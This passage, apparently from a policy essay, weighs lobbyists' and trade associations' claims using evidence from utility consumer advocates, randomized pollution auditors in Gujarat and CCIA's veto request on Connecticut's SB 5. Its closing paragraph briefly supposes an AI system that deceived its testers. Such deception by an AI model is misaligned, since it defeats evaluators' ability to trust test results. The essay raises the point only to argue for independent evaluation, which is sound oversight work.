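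Lobbying registers record who pays whom and roughly how much. They have helped researchers measure the growth of AI lobbying, but they do not record what lobbyists told officials, so nobody can use them to check a claim. They are probably most useful to a lobbyist's opponents. Since 2014 European Commissioners have published their meetings with lobbyists, and a consumer group that reads the list can at least ask for a meeting of its own. I know of no study linking registers to more accurate decisions.

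### Access to data and questioning by opponents

The best evidence on informed opponents comes from American electricity regulation. A state commission decides how much profit a power company may earn on its investments. Between 1970 and 2003, 33 states set up a consumer advocate, a public office that represents customers before the commission. In 2009 a typical office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million. The advocate has the right to see everything the company files, call its own witnesses, and appeal to the courts.

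*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) examined all 1,349 major reviews of electricity rates from 1980 to 2007. Commissions in states with a consumer advocate allowed returns on equity 0.45 percentage points lower than commissions elsewhere, which cost the average company $7.9 million a year, or 3.7% of its operating income. States where high bills are unpopular may be more likely both to create an advocate and to limit power companies' returns, so the study used changes over time and a statistical correction to separate the advocate's effect from that of public opinion.

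In Illinois, for example, Commonwealth Edison asked in 2006 for a $337 million increase in annual rates and a return of 11%. A consumer group, the Citizens Utility Board, hired an expert who calculated the right return by a different method and got a much lower figure. The state commission did not adopt that figure, but it commented on the value of the approach and allowed 10.045%, slightly less than the 10.19% its own staff had recommended. The group also challenged many of the company's claimed expenses and won on some.

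The study measures what commissions decided, but not whether their decisions were right. If allowed returns were too high to begin with, as some economists believe, the advocates moved them closer to the right level. If not, the advocates may have left companies short of money for new power lines. Advocates have the right both to see the data and to argue about it, so the study also cannot separate the effects of these two rights.

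Advocates have their own leanings. Fremeth and colleagues found that households did better than businesses in states with an advocate, which makes sense because elected politicians usually appoint the advocate and households vote.

Access to data can help even when there is no formal opponent. Outsiders can test CCIA's $600 billion estimate only because its chief economist published his assumptions. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that parties who dispute OSHA's estimates often rely on different data and assumptions. An official who can see both sets of numbers can find the assumption that causes the disagreement and focus on it.

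### Public experts

An agency with its own engineers does not have to take an industry's word for what is possible. The evidence for this comes mostly from what happens without them. OSHA's consultant on vinyl chloride relied largely on the industry and repeated the industry's mistake about feasibility. Twenty years later, in September 1995, the month Congress closed it, the Office of Technology Assessment still judged OSHA weak at gauging what leading-edge technology could do.

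Officials' own expertise may also make a trade association's messages less informative. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) found that this can happen when the official in Crawford and Sobel's model has some independent but imperfect information. This is probably because exaggeration is safer when the official's own knowledge will correct the worst of it. An agency's experts therefore have to know enough to replace what the association stops telling them, and adding only a little expertise might make matters worse.

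### Outside evaluators

The strongest evidence for any of these procedures is a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not serve one plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the going price was often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

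Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
- An independent agency repeated a fifth of the readings, without warning.
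- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings.

Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of the reported figures were just below it. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. The plants then polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones, which had the most to lose from an honest reading.

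Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most, though other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not hold in other industries or countries.

The experiment helps explain why certification did so little for Responsible Care. If Illinois lets each frontier AI developer choose and pay the auditor required by the state's new law, those auditors will have the same reason to please their clients as the auditors in Gujarat did. Repeat checks may also be harder for AI. An inspector can return to the same chimney two weeks later, but a second AI evaluator would need access to the same version of the model and agreement on what counts as a dangerous result.

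### Reviewing past predictions

An association that expects someone to check its forecasts has a reason to make them carefully. *A Theory of Advocates* models an adviser who deals with the same official over a series of important decisions. Each time, the official learns more about how accurate the advice was, so the adviser exaggerates less to keep some influence over later decisions.

Officials can compare old forecasts with what happened only if someone collects the evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment identified the lack of systematic information about the actual effects of rules as one of the two main faults in OSHA's analysis. It blamed procedural priorities, politics and tight budgets. OSHA also had little reason to spend money checking whether an old forecast was wrong.

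Choosing the measurements in advance also helps. For 1992, the National Safety Council counted 9,200 deaths at work in the United States and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 6,083, even though only the bureau included murders. The death rate reported by the council fell by more than half between 1972 and 1993, but part of the decline came from the shift away from factory work. With figures like these, each side could pick a source that supported its position. Narrower measures are more convincing. After OSHA limited cotton dust in 1978, crippling lung disease among textile workers fell from 20% of the workforce to about 1%.

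In a simple version, an agency issuing a rule would record the main predictions of trade associations, campaigners and the agency itself, say how it will measure the results, and publish the comparison five years later. No experiment has tested whether associations become more accurate under such a system, so the case for it rests on theory and its low cost.

### A request to veto an AI bill

CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut to veto SB 5, warning of fragmented rules. Its request shows how the procedures might work on a real submission. CCIA regularly opposes state AI bills, so Lamont could learn very little from its opposition alone, but he could have learned more from the details of the request.

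| Procedure | What was available | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| **Funding and membership** | A public list of CCIA's members | Which members wanted the veto, and whether any disagreed |
| **Data behind cost claims** | CCIA's national estimate of $600 billion | The cost of SB 5 to firms in Connecticut |
| **Questioning by opponents** | A hearing in March, two months before the request | A written reply to the request from the bill's supporters |
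| **Public expertise** | The state's own lawyers | A list of duties in SB 5 that clash with other states' laws |
| **Lobbying register** | Who was paying to lobby in the state | What they told officials in private |
| **Outside evaluator** | Nobody with a formal role | A cost estimate by someone CCIA had not chosen or paid |
| **Review of predictions** | A general warning | A dated prediction that someone could check |

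CCIA says on its website that its members employ more than 1.6 million people and invest more than $100 billion in research and development, and that virtually every state considered an AI bill in 2025. These figures show the size of its members and the extent of legislative activity, but a governor can't use them to determine whether SB 5 conflicts with other laws. Wording the same notice differently for two states is a nuisance for a company, while a real conflict arises if one state orders it to delete a record that another orders it to keep. Any lawyer can confirm such a conflict by reading the two laws.

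Lamont could have asked CCIA which products its members would withdraw from Connecticut, and by when. If the association had named several and they were still on sale two years later, the next governor would know to give its next request less weight. A refusal to name any would also have been informative.

None of this shows that CCIA was wrong. It may have heard from small companies struggling with several states' rules, while the governor had heard from none.

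### What the checks can cost

Requiring associations to name their members can frighten people away from joining. In 1958 the US Supreme Court allowed the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to withhold its membership list from the state of Alabama, because members had faced threats and lost their jobs when their names came out. Trade associations have had less success with the same argument. In 2009 a federal appeals court rejected the National Association of Manufacturers' claim that naming the members behind its lobbying would expose them to boycotts and harassment. The association had offered little evidence of this risk. A reasonable disclosure rule would cover companies and large donors but exempt individuals who pay a small subscription.

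Some companies would respond to disclosure by saying less, and officials would lose information, because the people who run a chemical plant or train an AI model know things about it that nobody else does. So it would be foolish to shut them out or to treat everything they say as advocacy. Officials can get more from them by asking for facts instead of conclusions. "What did your last three safety tests find?" is a better question than "Would this bill harm innovation?", because an engineer can answer it from records and an inspector can check the answer. If the records contain trade secrets, an agency can show them to the other side's experts under a confidentiality order, as American utility regulators often do.

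A source's bias does not make its claims false. In the Bayesian example, the association's prediction still raised the estimated chance of ruin from 10% to 12%. An official who lowered the estimate to 5% because the association was biased would also be making a mistake. EuropaBio had an obvious interest in complaining about the delays to engineered crops, but it was right about them. An official who distrusts a claim should rely on the other evidence, and look for more if the decision is important.

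### Campaign groups, unions and AI developers

Campaign groups exaggerate in the opposite direction. A group that raises money by warning about pesticides would probably condemn a new one whether or not it was dangerous, so its warning deserves about as much weight as a manufacturer's assurance. An announcement from the group that a pesticide was safe would be much more informative. Campaign groups should also have to say who pays them and show the data behind their numbers. Public Citizen published its method for counting AI lobbyists, so readers can see what they can't conclude from the counts.

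Evidence from unions is harder to weigh, because their members may gain from a safety rule but lose their jobs if it closes the plant. When a labour leader called the forecast of job losses from the vinyl chloride rule blackmail, the charge was more credible than it would have been from an environmental group, because workers would have been among the first to suffer if the forecast had been right. A union that calls a robot unsafe when its real objection is the threat to jobs deserves the same suspicion as a company that argues about innovation when its real objection is cost.

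It is often unclear in which direction AI developers are biased. A company that warns that its own technology could kill everyone seems to be speaking against its interest, but critics suspect such companies of gaining from the warning. If the company would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real, an official can learn little from it. Specific commitments are better evidence. OpenAI's early call for licensing required nothing of the company, and it later opposed SB 1047, which would have imposed real duties. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is somewhat more informative because the law carries fines, although Anthropic already had a framework of the kind the law requires.

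A developer's admission about a particular model is more useful still. If a company reports that its latest system deceived its testers, it risks losing customers and attracting regulators, and it gives outsiders a result they can try to reproduce. A claim that the system passed every test needs the safeguards that Duflo and colleagues applied to auditors in Gujarat. Someone other than the company should choose and pay the evaluator, and repeat a share of the tests without warning.
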